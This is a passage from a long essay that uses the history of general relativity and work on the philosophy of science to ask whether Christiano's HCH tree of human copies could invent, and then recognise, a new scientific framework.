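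In this model, the slow ring therefore helps most when a mistake does the least harm, at least when data are plentiful. Ten doctors who wrongly keep the old drug cure one fewer patient in every thousand. Ulcers were a different kind of problem. The theories differed greatly, and the misleading evidence was not bad luck, since another thousand samples with the same stain would probably have misled researchers again. Ignorance of Palmer's study might have kept more people working on bacteria, but so would a habit of trying a different stain.

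Unlike Kitcher's chemists, Zollman's doctors need to disagree, because nobody assigns them to a drug. If they all began with the same confidence and saw the same results, then in each round they would all prescribe the same drug.

### Searching a landscape

In Kitcher's and Zollman's models, scientists choose between two known options. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled scientists exploring many possible approaches to a research topic. Each point on a map is an approach, and its height is the importance of what that approach can reveal, which nobody knows in advance. "Followers" move towards approaches that others have already found fruitful, while "mavericks" avoid approaches that others have already tried. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks led followers to achieve more, and that in many fields a mixture of the two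 was ideal.

In 2015 the philosophers Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found errors behind these results, including a fault in the program that controlled the followers. They concluded that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from dividing the work in this way, and that deliberately seeking untried approaches is not always the best strategy. A mixture might still be best in some fields, but the 2009 simulations are not evidence for it.

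### Does diversity beat ability?

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page made the best-known claim about diverse groups in 2004. In their simulation, solvers search for a high value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value up to 100. Each solver has three different numbers between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. A solver with 3, 7 and 11 looks three places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with seven and eleven, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. In a team, each member continues from the point where the last one got stuck.

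Hong and Page measured how well each solver did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. The random team scored about two points higher on a 100-point scale. The best solvers tended to search in similar ways, so they got stuck in the same places.

They also proved a theorem, which a small example illustrates. Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, scored 70, 80, 90 and 100. Ann can reach 100 from anywhere except 80, where she gets stuck. Ben can reach 100 from 80 but gets stuck at 70 and 90. If they start from each solution equally often, Ann averages 95 and Ben averages 90. Two copies of Ann still average 95, because both get stuck at 80. Ann and Ben together always reach 100. In the theorem, a very large pool contains many copies of the single best solver, so a team of the best individuals consists entirely of copies of that solver, while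 a large enough random team includes every type.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected, because its assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. One assumption is that for every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it. She also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, rather than those of diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that random teams succeed because choosing at random tends to produce variety, so diversity does explain the result.

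Singer's explanation seems right, but that does not make the result general. In another 2019 paper, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how random the values on the ring were. On Hong and Page's ring, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so skill on one problem is a poor predictor of skill on another. When the values vary more smoothly, skill on one problem carries over to others, and a team of the best can beat a random one. Most scientific problems have some structure that experts learn, so the simulation does not justify preferring random teams to teams of experts. Thompson's objection to the theorem also stands, although the point about copies is useful even if easy to prove.

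### Known options and new ones

"Diversity" can mean spreading effort over known options or having different ideas of what the options are. Geology needed Wegener to propose that the continents move, and it needed people like du Toit to keep working on the idea when most geologists had rejected it. A lottery could have assigned geologists to work on continental drift, as du Toit did, but only after someone had thought of it.

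The models support spreading effort fairly well. Kitcher's and Strevens's results depend on many simplifications, but their central reason, that extra workers on one approach eventually add very little, does not depend on the exact formulas. Zollman's results are more fragile, though Rosenstock and her colleagues found that his claim about transient diversity held in all the models they examined. Spreading workers over existing methods also has a limit. In the example of the 100 chemists, there is a 0.10 chance that neither method works, so adding workers cannot raise the chance of success above 0.90 unless someone thinks of a third method.

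Hong and Page's simulation comes closer to modelling different ideas, because one solver checks solutions that another never would. But the modeller has set out the whole ring of possible solutions in advance, and a solver can immediately use any solution a teammate passes on. Darwin, by contrast, could hardly follow Galton's theory even though he had it in writing. Hong and Page's theorem doesn't show that any community contains the person it needs, because it assumes that somebody can always take the next step.

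The relay also requires everyone to agree which of two points has the higher value. Scientists from different frameworks often disagree about this, as followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus did when they weighed consistency against simplicity. So members who differ enough to think of different theories may also find it harder to agree that one of those theories is an improvement.

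## Could copies of one person produce a new framework?

Copies of one person would rarely disagree about whether a new theory is an improvement, because they share standards. But they also start with the same ideas, so it is unclear whether any of them would propose a theory that breaks with the framework they all learned.

In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that the ten-level tree, with about three million person-years of labour, could solve. Christiano replied that it depends on the human, but guessed that going from "no calculus to general relativity" was in the right range, at least if the copies can pass each other pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it then asked him to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, but the thread ended without an answer.

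A lack of labour would probably not stop the copies. About 250 years passed between the invention of calculus and Einstein's theory. A thousand physicists working throughout that time, far more than there were for most of it, would have put in 250,000 person-years, about a twelfth of the tree's total.

Copies who only think cannot find out what a magnet does to a wire, and Einstein's reasoning depended on experiments of that kind. He started from a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light. Special relativity grew out of Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and Maxwell relied on decades of laboratory work by Michael Faraday and others. The guess makes sense only if somebody gives the copies the experimental results and asks for a theory that explains them.

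### Yudkowsky's objections

"Capability amplification" is Christiano's name for making a more capable reasoner out of many copies of a weaker one. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that this scheme would not work. MIRI published the exchange on its site, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

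Yudkowsky imagined copies who each work for at most a day. They know only arithmetic, but are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. A network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them to reduce its error. It helps to know how the slope of the error changes from place to place, but the full table of these changes, the Hessian, has a row and a column for every weight. With a million weights, that is a trillion entries. The method never writes the table out. It needs only the effect of the table H on one direction v at a time, which it can estimate from two slopes:

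Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w)] / ε,

where g(w) is the slope at the weights w, and ε is a small number.

He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor for it. Acceleration gives people without calculus some feel for a second derivative. But he doubted that any metaphor could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for them to use it in a design, or that someone without calculus would come up with such a metaphor. Kuhn would have agreed, since he thought students learn a concept by working through exemplars rather than reading a description.

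Yudkowsky did see one way the copies might succeed. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass questions to one another by phone number, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who speaks no Chinese but produces Chinese answers by following written rules. Copies following rules in this way could carry out any computation, including one that invents the method. But each of them would be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine" (a simple abstract computer), and Yudkowsky worried that their good intentions would not carry over to a computation that none of them understood. The copies might also produce the equations of general relativity without any of them having learned to think in terms of curved space-time.

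Christiano answered that experiments were the way to settle the matter, and that he thought copies could do things that seemed harder to him than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. He attributed the disagreement to different intuitions about how far mental work can be divided. In the comments, a defender of the proposal expected good demonstrations with human teams within one or two years. Asked two years later, the defender called the progress reasonable but much slower than hoped. That counts somewhat against the optimists, although those teams were far smaller than the imagined tree of copies.

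Yudkowsky objected to the copies' short lives, not to the copying. He wrote that "a civilization of Pauls could do nice things" if the copies of Christiano were long-lived. He believed Christiano's training method ruled this out, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month at a time. Longer lives and better tools would remove much of this objection, but the copies would still be just as alike.

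Another of Yudkowsky's objections applies however long the copies live. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a model of how copies could improve on the person they started from. AlphaGo improves by searching ahead, training a network to imitate the result of the search, and then searching again with the better network. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo gets corrections from outside. He imagined a different program that plays somewhat better the longer it runs but never learns who won. If its play stops improving at some point, a network trained to start from there will not get past that point either.

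Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting the human think for as long as he likes, but he did not consider this a strong objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. For general relativity, the question is then whether one physicist trained in the old physics could have reached it with enough time. Albert Einstein received his diploma from the Zurich Polytechnic in 1900, the same year that Hugh finished his training.

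### From a falling man to November 1915

In November 1907, Einstein was working at the Swiss patent office in Bern and trying to fit gravity into special relativity, which he had published two years earlier. It occurred to him that a man falling from a roof does not feel his own weight. If the man lets go of his tools, they stay beside him, because all bodies fall alike. Physicists had known this since Galileo, but in Newton's theory it is a coincidence that the mass in f = ma always equals the mass in the law of gravity. Einstein turned this equality into the principle that no experiment in a small closed room can distinguish being at rest in a gravitational field from accelerating through empty space.

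It follows that gravity bends light. Suppose that a beam crosses an accelerating room of width L. The crossing takes a time L/c, and meanwhile the floor has risen by

½a(L/c)²,

so to someone in the room the beam curves downwards by that amount. By Einstein's principle, the same must happen in a room at rest on the earth. For a room ten metres wide, the drop is about the width of a small atomic nucleus.

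In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the sun should bend a ray of starlight that just grazes its edge. He got

2GM / c²R,

where R is the sun's radius, or 0.83 arcseconds with the figures he used. A German astronomer, Johann von Soldner, had obtained almost the same number a century earlier by treating light as a stream of particles in Newton's theory. Einstein's new principle had so far given him the old answer, and the true value is twice as large. Nobody found this out at the time. Rain spoiled an attempt to measure the bending during an eclipse in Brazil in 1912, and the outbreak of war stopped a German expedition to the Crimea in 1914.

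By 1912 Einstein suspected that gravity had something to do with geometry. One reason was a thought experiment about a spinning disc. According to special relativity, a measuring rod laid along the moving rim contracts, while one laid along a radius does not, so more rods fit round the rim. If the rim moves at half the speed of light, the measured circumference is 3.63 times the diameter instead of 3.14 times. Since acceleration is equivalent to gravity, Euclid's geometry might also fail in a gravitational field.

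Einstein did not know the mathematics he needed. That summer he moved back to Zurich and asked Marcel Grossmann for help. Grossmann, by then a professor of geometry, was a former classmate whose lecture notes Einstein had relied on as a student. He searched the literature and found that Bernhard Riemann and his successors had already worked out a geometry of curved spaces with any number of dimensions.

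Einstein's notebook from the following months contains equations very close to the final ones. He gave them up, partly because he expected a weak, steady gravitational field to slow clocks but leave space flat. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a draft theory with different equations. He and his friend Michele Besso, an engineer, calculated what it implied for Mercury and got 18 arcseconds a century instead of 43. Einstein did not publish the figure, and he kept the theory for more than two years.

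| Theory | Bending of starlight at the sun's edge (arcseconds) | Mercury's extra motion (arcseconds a century) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence principle, 1911 | 0.83 | No calculation |
| Draft theory, 1913 | 0.83 | 18 |
| General relativity, November 1915 | 1.7 | 43 |
| Observation | About 1.75 | 43 |

Einstein abandoned the draft theory in 1915. The Italian mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita had found a mistake in one of his proofs, and in September Einstein realised that the theory did not treat rotation as he had intended. Meanwhile David Hilbert, a leading mathematician who had heard him lecture in Göttingen that summer, was working on equations of his own. Einstein returned to equations like those he had rejected and presented four papers to the Prussian Academy in four weeks. On 18 November he reported the correct figure for Mercury, which he had calculated within days by reusing the method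 he had worked out with Besso. From the calculation he also learned that even a weak field curves space, and this curvature doubles the bending of light. A week later he had the final equations.

### What Einstein got from other people

Nearly all the evidence Einstein used was available in 1900. Physicists knew that bodies fall alike, astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and Maxwell's theory was in the textbooks. A Hugh who finished his training in 1900 would have had these facts. Near the end of his work on general relativity, Einstein got outside correction from Mercury's motion, as AlphaGo does from the result of a game.

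The decisive physical ideas were Einstein's own, but he got a good deal of help from other people. Some of that help was labour and checking. Besso helped with the Mercury calculation, and Levi-Civita found a mistake in a proof. Copies of Einstein could have done both. A thousand copies might have noticed the trouble with rotation in 1913.

Other people also supplied knowledge that Einstein lacked. Hermann Minkowski, who had taught him mathematics in Zurich, showed in 1908 that special relativity could be written as the geometry of a four-dimensional space-time. Einstein at first thought this needlessly learned, but later found he could not do without it. Grossmann introduced him to Riemann's geometry, which mathematicians had developed for reasons largely unrelated to gravity.

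Copies without a library would have had to invent the methods that Grossmann found. They may have had some chance of doing so. Einstein had attended lectures on Gauss's theory of curved surfaces, which was Riemann's starting point, and mathematicians took about 75 years to get from Gauss to those methods. The tree has far more labour than those few mathematicians had, and mathematics divides into lemmas better than most subjects. However, the copies would have needed a reason to develop this branch of mathematics instead of another, and the spinning disc gives only a hint of one.

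Einstein believed that a weak gravitational field leaves space flat, and neither Besso nor Grossmann corrected him. This is the best example in this history of a blind spot that copies would share. It delayed him by nearly three years, even though he already had the right kind of equation, and a vote among copies of him in 1913 would have confirmed the mistake. He abandoned the belief after doing a calculation with equations that did not assume it. Copies can therefore escape a shared assumption if some of them work on theories that lack it, even before any of them doubts it.

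### Can a team match any kind of reasoning?

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano asked whether large enough teams of people can carry out reasoning of any complexity, or whether some methods of reasoning work but are beyond human understanding. His definition compares a question-answering system A with every computer program C that is simple enough for A's budget. Let X be any quantity, and let A(X) be the system's estimate of it. A is universal if an observer who learns anything, I, about what A and C believe should still have

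E[X | I] = E[A(X) | I].

For example, if A's estimate is 10 and C's is 20, the observer should expect about 10, because A has already accounted for whatever made C's estimate worth considering. If HCH were universal, no program of comparable size could contain a useful framework that the copies could not understand.

Christiano sketched how the copies might do this. Suppose a program searches through possible laws, finds an unfamiliar one that fits past observations, and uses it to predict new observations. The copies can work out the law's consequences, calculate how probable it makes the observations, and conclude by Bayes' rule that it is probably right. This gets harder when nobody knows what the program's internal quantities stand for. The copies then have to search for a hypothesis that connects those quantities with things they already know. He called this part of the discussion speculative,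 and was most worried about methods that work without any argument a person could follow.

In these examples the program's search has already found the new law, and the copies have to learn it. They could run such a search themselves, but an undirected search through all possible laws is far too large for the ten-level tree. The sketch therefore gives more support to the view that copies could learn to use a strange framework than to the view that they would invent it.

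The definition also depends on who the observer is. Christiano noted that if the observer knows a fact the copies do not, the copies are not universal from the observer's point of view. A physicist of 1900 might therefore judge a tree of physicists of 1900 to be universal, while Einstein in 1916 would have disagreed. Christiano hoped for a better definition based on justified belief, but he remarked that philosophers had long worked on that problem without producing what he needed.

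### Ramanujan and the numbered houses

The reasoning that leads to a new idea may be impossible to write down. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu raised this possibility with Christiano, using the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who recorded thousands of results, many without proof. Mathematicians have since confirmed nearly all of them, so explicit steps are enough to check his work, but Zhu saw no reason to think they could replace the intuitions that produced it.

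His example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan at once gave a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside a fraction, and so on) that solved all such puzzles. When a friend asked how he did it, he said that he knew the answer had to be a continued fraction, and that it then came to his mind.

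A commenter on Zhu's post thought that this flash of insight was less mysterious than it looks. The two totals are equal when

x² = n(n + 1)/2,

and multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, a type that mathematicians had long solved with continued fractions. Here the fractions approach the square root of 2, and one of them, 577/408, gives n = 288 and x = 204. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. He or she also mentioned that Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believed Ramanujan had worked out every step.

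This somewhat weakens Zhu's example, because a tree could find the same solution by small steps. But the steps are easy to list once someone has recognised the type of equation, and Ramanujan recognised it because of years of practice. Another commenter pointed out that if the copies had to work out how an unfamiliar reasoner's methods succeed, the effort required might grow much faster than the size of the reasoner.

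Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's proposals, made a more general argument, which a defender of the scheme reported in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. A person may have learned a skill that is stored only in the connections of his brain and that he can use only on the kind of input he learned it from. A scientist, for example, may have to hold a whole hypothesis in his head before he can use his training. If each copy sees only a fragment, the skill is lost. The defender agreed, and said that the copies would have to develop the skill again from scratch. He thought that scientific theories were safer than skills, because anything people can write down formally can be spread over many copies. In his view, intuition is only a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps also reach, and the copies have time for slow methods.

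That account fits Einstein's use of Riemann's geometry reasonably well, since a mathematician could have checked each line once Grossmann had shown it to him. It fits his work in 1907 poorly, because nothing in the formulas of Newton's theory singles out the falling man as important. Einstein had to see that a familiar coincidence was worth turning into a principle, and then trust that principle for eight years, even while his equations were wrong.

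### Starting the copies in different places

In *Epistemology of HCH* (2021), Adam Shimi applied Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to research about HCH. He distinguished three ways of studying HCH: as a philosophical account of enlightened judgment, as a step towards a practical design, and as a model of computation. He did not discuss whether the copies could produce a new paradigm, but he mentioned a relevant intuition, that enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives on a problem and not only the most obvious one. Copies of Hugh meet this condition only if they can reach different perspectives from the same starting point.

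The Hugh at the top could try to produce a new framework by assigning copies to rival assumptions, by lot if necessary, and telling each to work out the consequences whether or not he believes them. Suppose he lists 1,000 things that physicists take for granted. There are about 166 million ways to pick three of them to deny together, and the ten-level tree has enough labour for almost a week of work on each. General relativity requires denying at least three assumptions: that distant clocks can always agree, that space is flat, and that gravity is a force.

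Hugh may not list the right assumptions, however, because it is hard to list a belief one has never noticed. Breaking problems into small parts would help, since a copy who receives a very basic question has to spell out what others leave unsaid. Einstein reached the relativity of simultaneity by asking how to set two distant clocks to the same time. A greater difficulty is that denying an assumption does not supply a replacement. "Space is not flat" leaves infinitely many possible geometries, and a week is too short to find out which of them is promising. Einstein's draft theory of 1913 already denied all three assumptions, and it was still wrong.

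Hugh would also have to think the project was worth the work. Max Planck was among the first to support special relativity, but in 1913 he reportedly advised Einstein not to work on gravity, because Einstein would not succeed and nobody would believe him if he did. A tree of Planck copies might never have assigned anyone to the problem.

### One physicist in a thousand

The best reason to think that copies could produce a new framework is that new frameworks have always had to be started by people trained in the old ones. Newton learned Aristotle's physics as a student, Lavoisier learned about phlogiston, and Einstein learned Newton's mechanics. So training in one framework does not make it impossible to think of another. But these examples show only that some people can do it, and the tree contains copies of just one person, who may not be one of them.

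Two explanations could account for why one physicist in a group of a thousand, roughly the number who held academic posts in 1900, found general relativity. Every competent physicist may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it in a forty-year career, or one physicist in a thousand may have been bound to find it while the rest never would have. On either explanation, the chance that somebody in a group of a thousand finds the theory is about 63%, so the discovery itself doesn't favor one explanation over the other.

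Three million person-years is about 75,000 careers. On the first explanation, copies of any competent physicist would almost certainly find the theory. On the second, copies of a randomly chosen physicist would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, and adding more copies would not change that.

Independent discoveries are some evidence for the first explanation. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each developed non-Euclidean geometry, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each thought of natural selection. Such coincidences would be rare if only one person in a generation could have had each idea. But they show only that two or three people could have had it, which doesn't mean that anyone could.

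The other attempts at a theory of gravity suggest that copies of one person might not produce a new framework. Between 1911 and 1914 Max Abraham, Gunnar Nordström and Gustav Mie all published theories that tried to take account of special relativity. They had learned much the same physics as Einstein and were working on the same problem at the same time. Nordström's theory was simple and consistent, but it kept the flat space-time of special relativity and predicted that the sun would not bend light and that Mercury's orbit would turn slowly in the wrong direction. With a few thousand more years, Nordström might have reached curved space-time by himself, or he might have gone on improving the theory he had.

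Einstein spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and even with that much time he did not find one. Nobody else has found one that physicists accept, so the problem may simply be hard. But although his assistants changed, his general approach changed much less, and a million more copies of him might not have tried a different approach.

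Christiano's guess therefore seems reasonable for a tree of copies of Einstein, if they have the experimental results and each has enough time to absorb what the others have learned. For copies of an ordinary good physicist, the guess depends on the first explanation being closer to the truth than the second, and the historical record is too short to show that it is.

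## Would the copies recognise a better framework?

Suppose one copy of Hugh works out general relativity and sends it up the tree. The copies above him all learned Newton's physics, and the theory reaches the top only if they accept it. Physicists with the same training had to decide whether to accept it after 1915, so the history of how scientists change their minds is some guide to what the copies would do.

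### Do opponents change their minds?

Kuhn thought no single argument wins over a whole community. Some scientists accept a new theory because it solves the problem that caused the crisis, others because it predicts something surprising or because they find it more elegant. The first to adopt it act partly on faith, since it has solved few problems yet, and the rest follow a few at a time. In the extract *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos wanted to present revolutions as "rational progress rather than as religious conversions".

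Kuhn kept the word "conversion", but in his 1969 postscript he distinguished it from persuasion. For Kuhn, a physicist who first meets relativity in middle age may be persuaded by the arguments for it without being converted, because he still thinks in Newton's terms, like someone who speaks a foreign language by translating each sentence in his head.

Max Planck was more pessimistic. In his *Scientific Autobiography*, published after his death in 1947, he wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020) quotes another version of the remark, "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul."

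Planck was recalling a quarrel in the 1890s with the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and others over the theory of heat, but it is a poor example of his rule. Ostwald also denied that atoms existed, but in 1909, aged 55, he announced that experiments had convinced him they did. Planck had distrusted atoms too, and changed his mind at 42 during the work that led to quantum theory.

In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested Planck's remark against the reception of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Age had a small effect, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in whether they accepted evolution, so the journal's statement that it had no influence is a little too strong.

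Even a tenth is more than it sounds. If half of a group accepts a theory and age accounts for a tenth of the variation, about two thirds of the younger half accept it and only one third of the older half. So the study leaves room for older scientists to have been noticeably slower. It is better evidence against the claim that a theory has to wait for its opponents to die, because most British scientists came round to evolution within those ten years. (Many of them still rejected natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how species change, so some had accepted his conclusion without his framework.)

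Hektoen International also describes a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the modern theory of how continents move, earlier than younger ones did. Perhaps the older geologists had more secure posts and so had less to lose by changing their minds.

The best-known support for Planck is *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019). It examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. For each paper on which a scientist was the senior author in the last five years of life, a program collected other papers on closely related topics, and the economists treated each collection as a small field. They compared 3,076 of these fields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

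| Papers in the field after the leading scientist's death | Change relative to similar fields |
|---|---|
| By the scientist's past co-authors | Down 20.7% |
| By everyone else | Up 8.6% |
| By everyone else, in the most-cited 1% of papers | Up about 38% |

The 8.6% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 3% to 15%. The growth came from papers by outsiders that dealt with the field's main topics but cited none of its earlier papers. The number of papers by non-collaborators that did cite earlier work in the field showed no clear change.

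These results do not show that the leading scientists refused to believe anything. Azoulay and colleagues regard the work they studied as normal science, and they note that tests have given little support to the claim that established scientists are slower to accept new paradigms. The leading scientists also seem not to have blocked newcomers by controlling grants, since fewer than 1% of them sat on the panels that judge applications. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in his own field. Fewer outsiders came in where the dead scientist's collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

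A new idea can fail because people do not believe it, or because people who might develop it stay out of a field that someone else dominates. The copies in HCH have no careers, grants or reputations, so only disbelief could stop them, whereas researchers in a university department can face both obstacles.

But if Planck had been right, the tree would be worse off than physics, because each new copy is another Newtonian and no new generation ever grows up. The reception of Darwin is more encouraging, because most of those scientists changed their minds during their own working lives. They had years to do it, though, while a copy in the ten-level tree has one day.

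### How a new framework can look better from inside the old one

If scientists do change their minds, it matters whether they have good reasons, and whether they can see those reasons before they change. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up these questions in a 1977 essay, *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*. One of his everyday examples is a man who believes his employers and colleagues value him highly, until he is suddenly fired. He needs to find out what they really thought, and how he could have misread them for so long.

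The philosopher of mathematics David Corfield quotes MacIntyre's answer in *More about MacIntyre* (2006). A person gets out of such a crisis by finding a new account of events that explains both why his old beliefs were reasonable and why they misled him so badly. MacIntyre thought scientific revolutions worked the same way, and in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he applied the idea to rival traditions of thought. A tradition in crisis may meet a rival that solves the problems it could not solve and explains why it could not. Its members can then recognise the rival as better by their own standards. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, finds that MacIntyre kept to this position in all his later philosophical work.

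General relativity does what MacIntyre asked. By Einstein's formula, the closest point of a planet's orbit moves most for planets near the sun, which explains why astronomers had noticed a problem with Mercury and not with Jupiter. The formula also predicts a shift of about 8.6 arcseconds a century for Venus, but Venus's orbit is so nearly circular that its closest point is hard to locate, and nineteenth-century astronomers could not have detected so small a movement. A Newtonian can follow this explanation of why his theory worked so well and where it broke down, but he has no similar explanation of Einstein's theory.

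A false theory can also come with a good story about why people used to disbelieve it, as conspiracy theories usually do. The story about Mercury is better evidence because it could have failed. If the formula had given 18 arcseconds, as Einstein's draft theory did, explaining why Newtonians had overlooked the truth would not have rescued the theory.

MacIntyre also did not think that a crisis ends in certainty. He wrote that the most anyone can claim is "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far", and people's idea of what makes an account the best will also change. He contrasted Hamlet, who can no longer be sure what would count as the truth about his family, with Jane Austen's Emma, who discovers that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's position and adopts Mr Knightley's view. Nothing in the novel suggests that his view might be wrong in turn, and MacIntyre complained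 that philosophers have usually been like Emma.

On his account, a person can see that the rival is better once it has explained why the old theory failed. Michael Friedman, an American philosopher of science, asked what could make a new framework reasonable before that. He gave his answer in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001) and summarised it the next year in *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science*.

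Friedman argued that some principles of a theory give the rest of it a definite meaning. According to Newton's law of gravity, all bodies accelerate towards each other. But acceleration has to be measured relative to something, and no body can serve as an unaccelerated reference if every body is accelerating. Newton's laws of motion define which frames of reference count as unaccelerated. In general relativity, Einstein's equations describe how matter curves space-time. Using them to predict how planets move also requires the equivalence principle, according to which freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths in that space-time.

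These principles change during a revolution, and Friedman held that an experiment cannot settle the matter in the usual way because the two sides don't yet agree on what would count as a test. He thought Kuhn's criteria, such as accuracy, show only that science keeps getting better at prediction, and do not give people with different principles a way to reason with each other.

Friedman's solution has two parts. The first is that physicists can derive the old theory as an approximation to the new one, but this helps only people who already accept the new one. The second is that they can reach the new principles by altering the old ones step by step. In Aristotle's physics, heavy bodies naturally fall towards the centre of the earth and heavenly bodies naturally move in circles. Galileo kept the circular motion but applied it to a ball rolling on level ground, which he thought would go round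 the earth at a steady speed. Over 100 metres that circle differs from a straight line by less than a millimetre, so he could treat the motion as straight, and his successors could drop the circle altogether.

Philosophers and philosophically minded scientists help make such steps look reasonable. Hermann von Helmholtz held that people could discover the geometry of space by measuring it with rigid rods. Henri Poincaré thought that scientists choose a geometry by convention and would always choose Euclid's because it is the simplest. Friedman argued that Einstein drew on Poincaré's idea of convention in special relativity, then followed Helmholtz in his reasoning about the spinning disc. The disc's measured ratio of circumference to diameter is 3.63 on either view, but only someone who accepts Helmholtz's view would conclude that the geometry is not Euclidean, rather than that the rods have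 shrunk.

This is a convincing account of what made curved space thinkable for Einstein, but Friedman chose this debate knowing what came of it. Physicists in 1900 could have read many philosophical disputes, and nothing marked this one as worth studying over the others. Friedman also recognised quantum mechanics as an exception, which Corfield describes in *Friedman's Dynamics of Reason* as arriving without such philosophical preparation. Physicists accepted it within a few years anyway, mostly because it gave the right answers.

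The copies could do some of this philosophical work themselves, since it needs no laboratory. Hugh could assign one copy to defend Helmholtz's view and another to defend Poincaré's. The first copy who comes to think in terms of curved space-time would have to do more of this work before his day ends, because the copy who reads his note still thinks in Newton's terms. If the note states only the final equations, the next copy has no reason to treat them as physics.

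### What can the person at the top check?

If the whole theory does reach the Hugh at the top, he can ask the copies to put its results into his own vocabulary or learn the new one himself. A first course in general relativity takes perhaps 150 hours for a graduate student who already knows special relativity. At ten hours a day, Hugh would need more than two weeks. He can't hand the learning over to his copies, because a copy who has spent a day on chapter one can pass on his notes but not his new habits of thought. The next copy would still think in Newtonian terms and would have the notes to read as well.

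If Hugh asks for a translation, the copies can give him a rule for calculating orbits and a list of its predictions, and he can check the arithmetic. By Kuhn's distinction, he could be persuaded but not converted. That may be enough if he only wants to know where Mercury will be next year.

Hugh might also ask other copies whether the theory is sound. They would catch slips in the algebra. But a copy who looks for faults in a theory without a force of gravity will probably ask what pulls the planets, and the lack of an answer is a fault only by the standards that he and Hugh both learned. Hugh would learn from their agreement what he would have thought if he had looked harder.

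In Christiano's brute-force search, a one-gigabyte file has to win about eight billion comparisons to reach the top. If the copies accidentally picked the wrong file once in a billion comparisons, the best file would have only about one chance in 3,000 of surviving. Repeated votes can remove such accidents but not a preference that every copy shares. Such a preference could eliminate the best file in a single comparison, for instance if the copies chose a well-written book that repairs Newton's theory with clouds of dust over a textbook of general relativity.

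Predictions help in comparing frameworks because they can be checked against observations. In May 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during a total eclipse, from Brazil and from the island of Príncipe off West Africa. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would shift the apparent position of a star at its edge by 1.75 arcseconds. If light falls as matter does in Newton's theory, the shift is 0.87. One instrument in Brazil gave 1.98 and the one on Príncipe gave 1.61. Someone who knows nothing about curved space-time can see that both results are closer to Einstein's prediction.

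Even here the astronomers had to use their judgment, because a second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure. They gave this result little weight because the telescope's images were blurred. They seem to have been right, since astronomers at Greenwich got about 1.55 when they remeasured the photographs by machine in 1979. But a committee of copies who all expected 0.87 might have trusted the blurred images. Photographs of another eclipse could correct this mistake, provided that somebody outside the tree took them.

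### What replaces predictions in ethics?

Christiano wanted HCH to define enlightened judgment, which includes judgments about what is good. No observation, such as a photograph of an eclipse, can settle questions of that kind.

The usual substitute is people's judgments about particular cases. A philosopher proposes a principle, finds a case where it gives an answer she cannot accept, and changes either the principle or her mind about the case. John Rawls called the state in which nothing more needs changing "reflective equilibrium". Copies could do this on a very large scale, but it is a weaker test than observing an eclipse because a person's judgments about cases come from the same upbringing as her principles.

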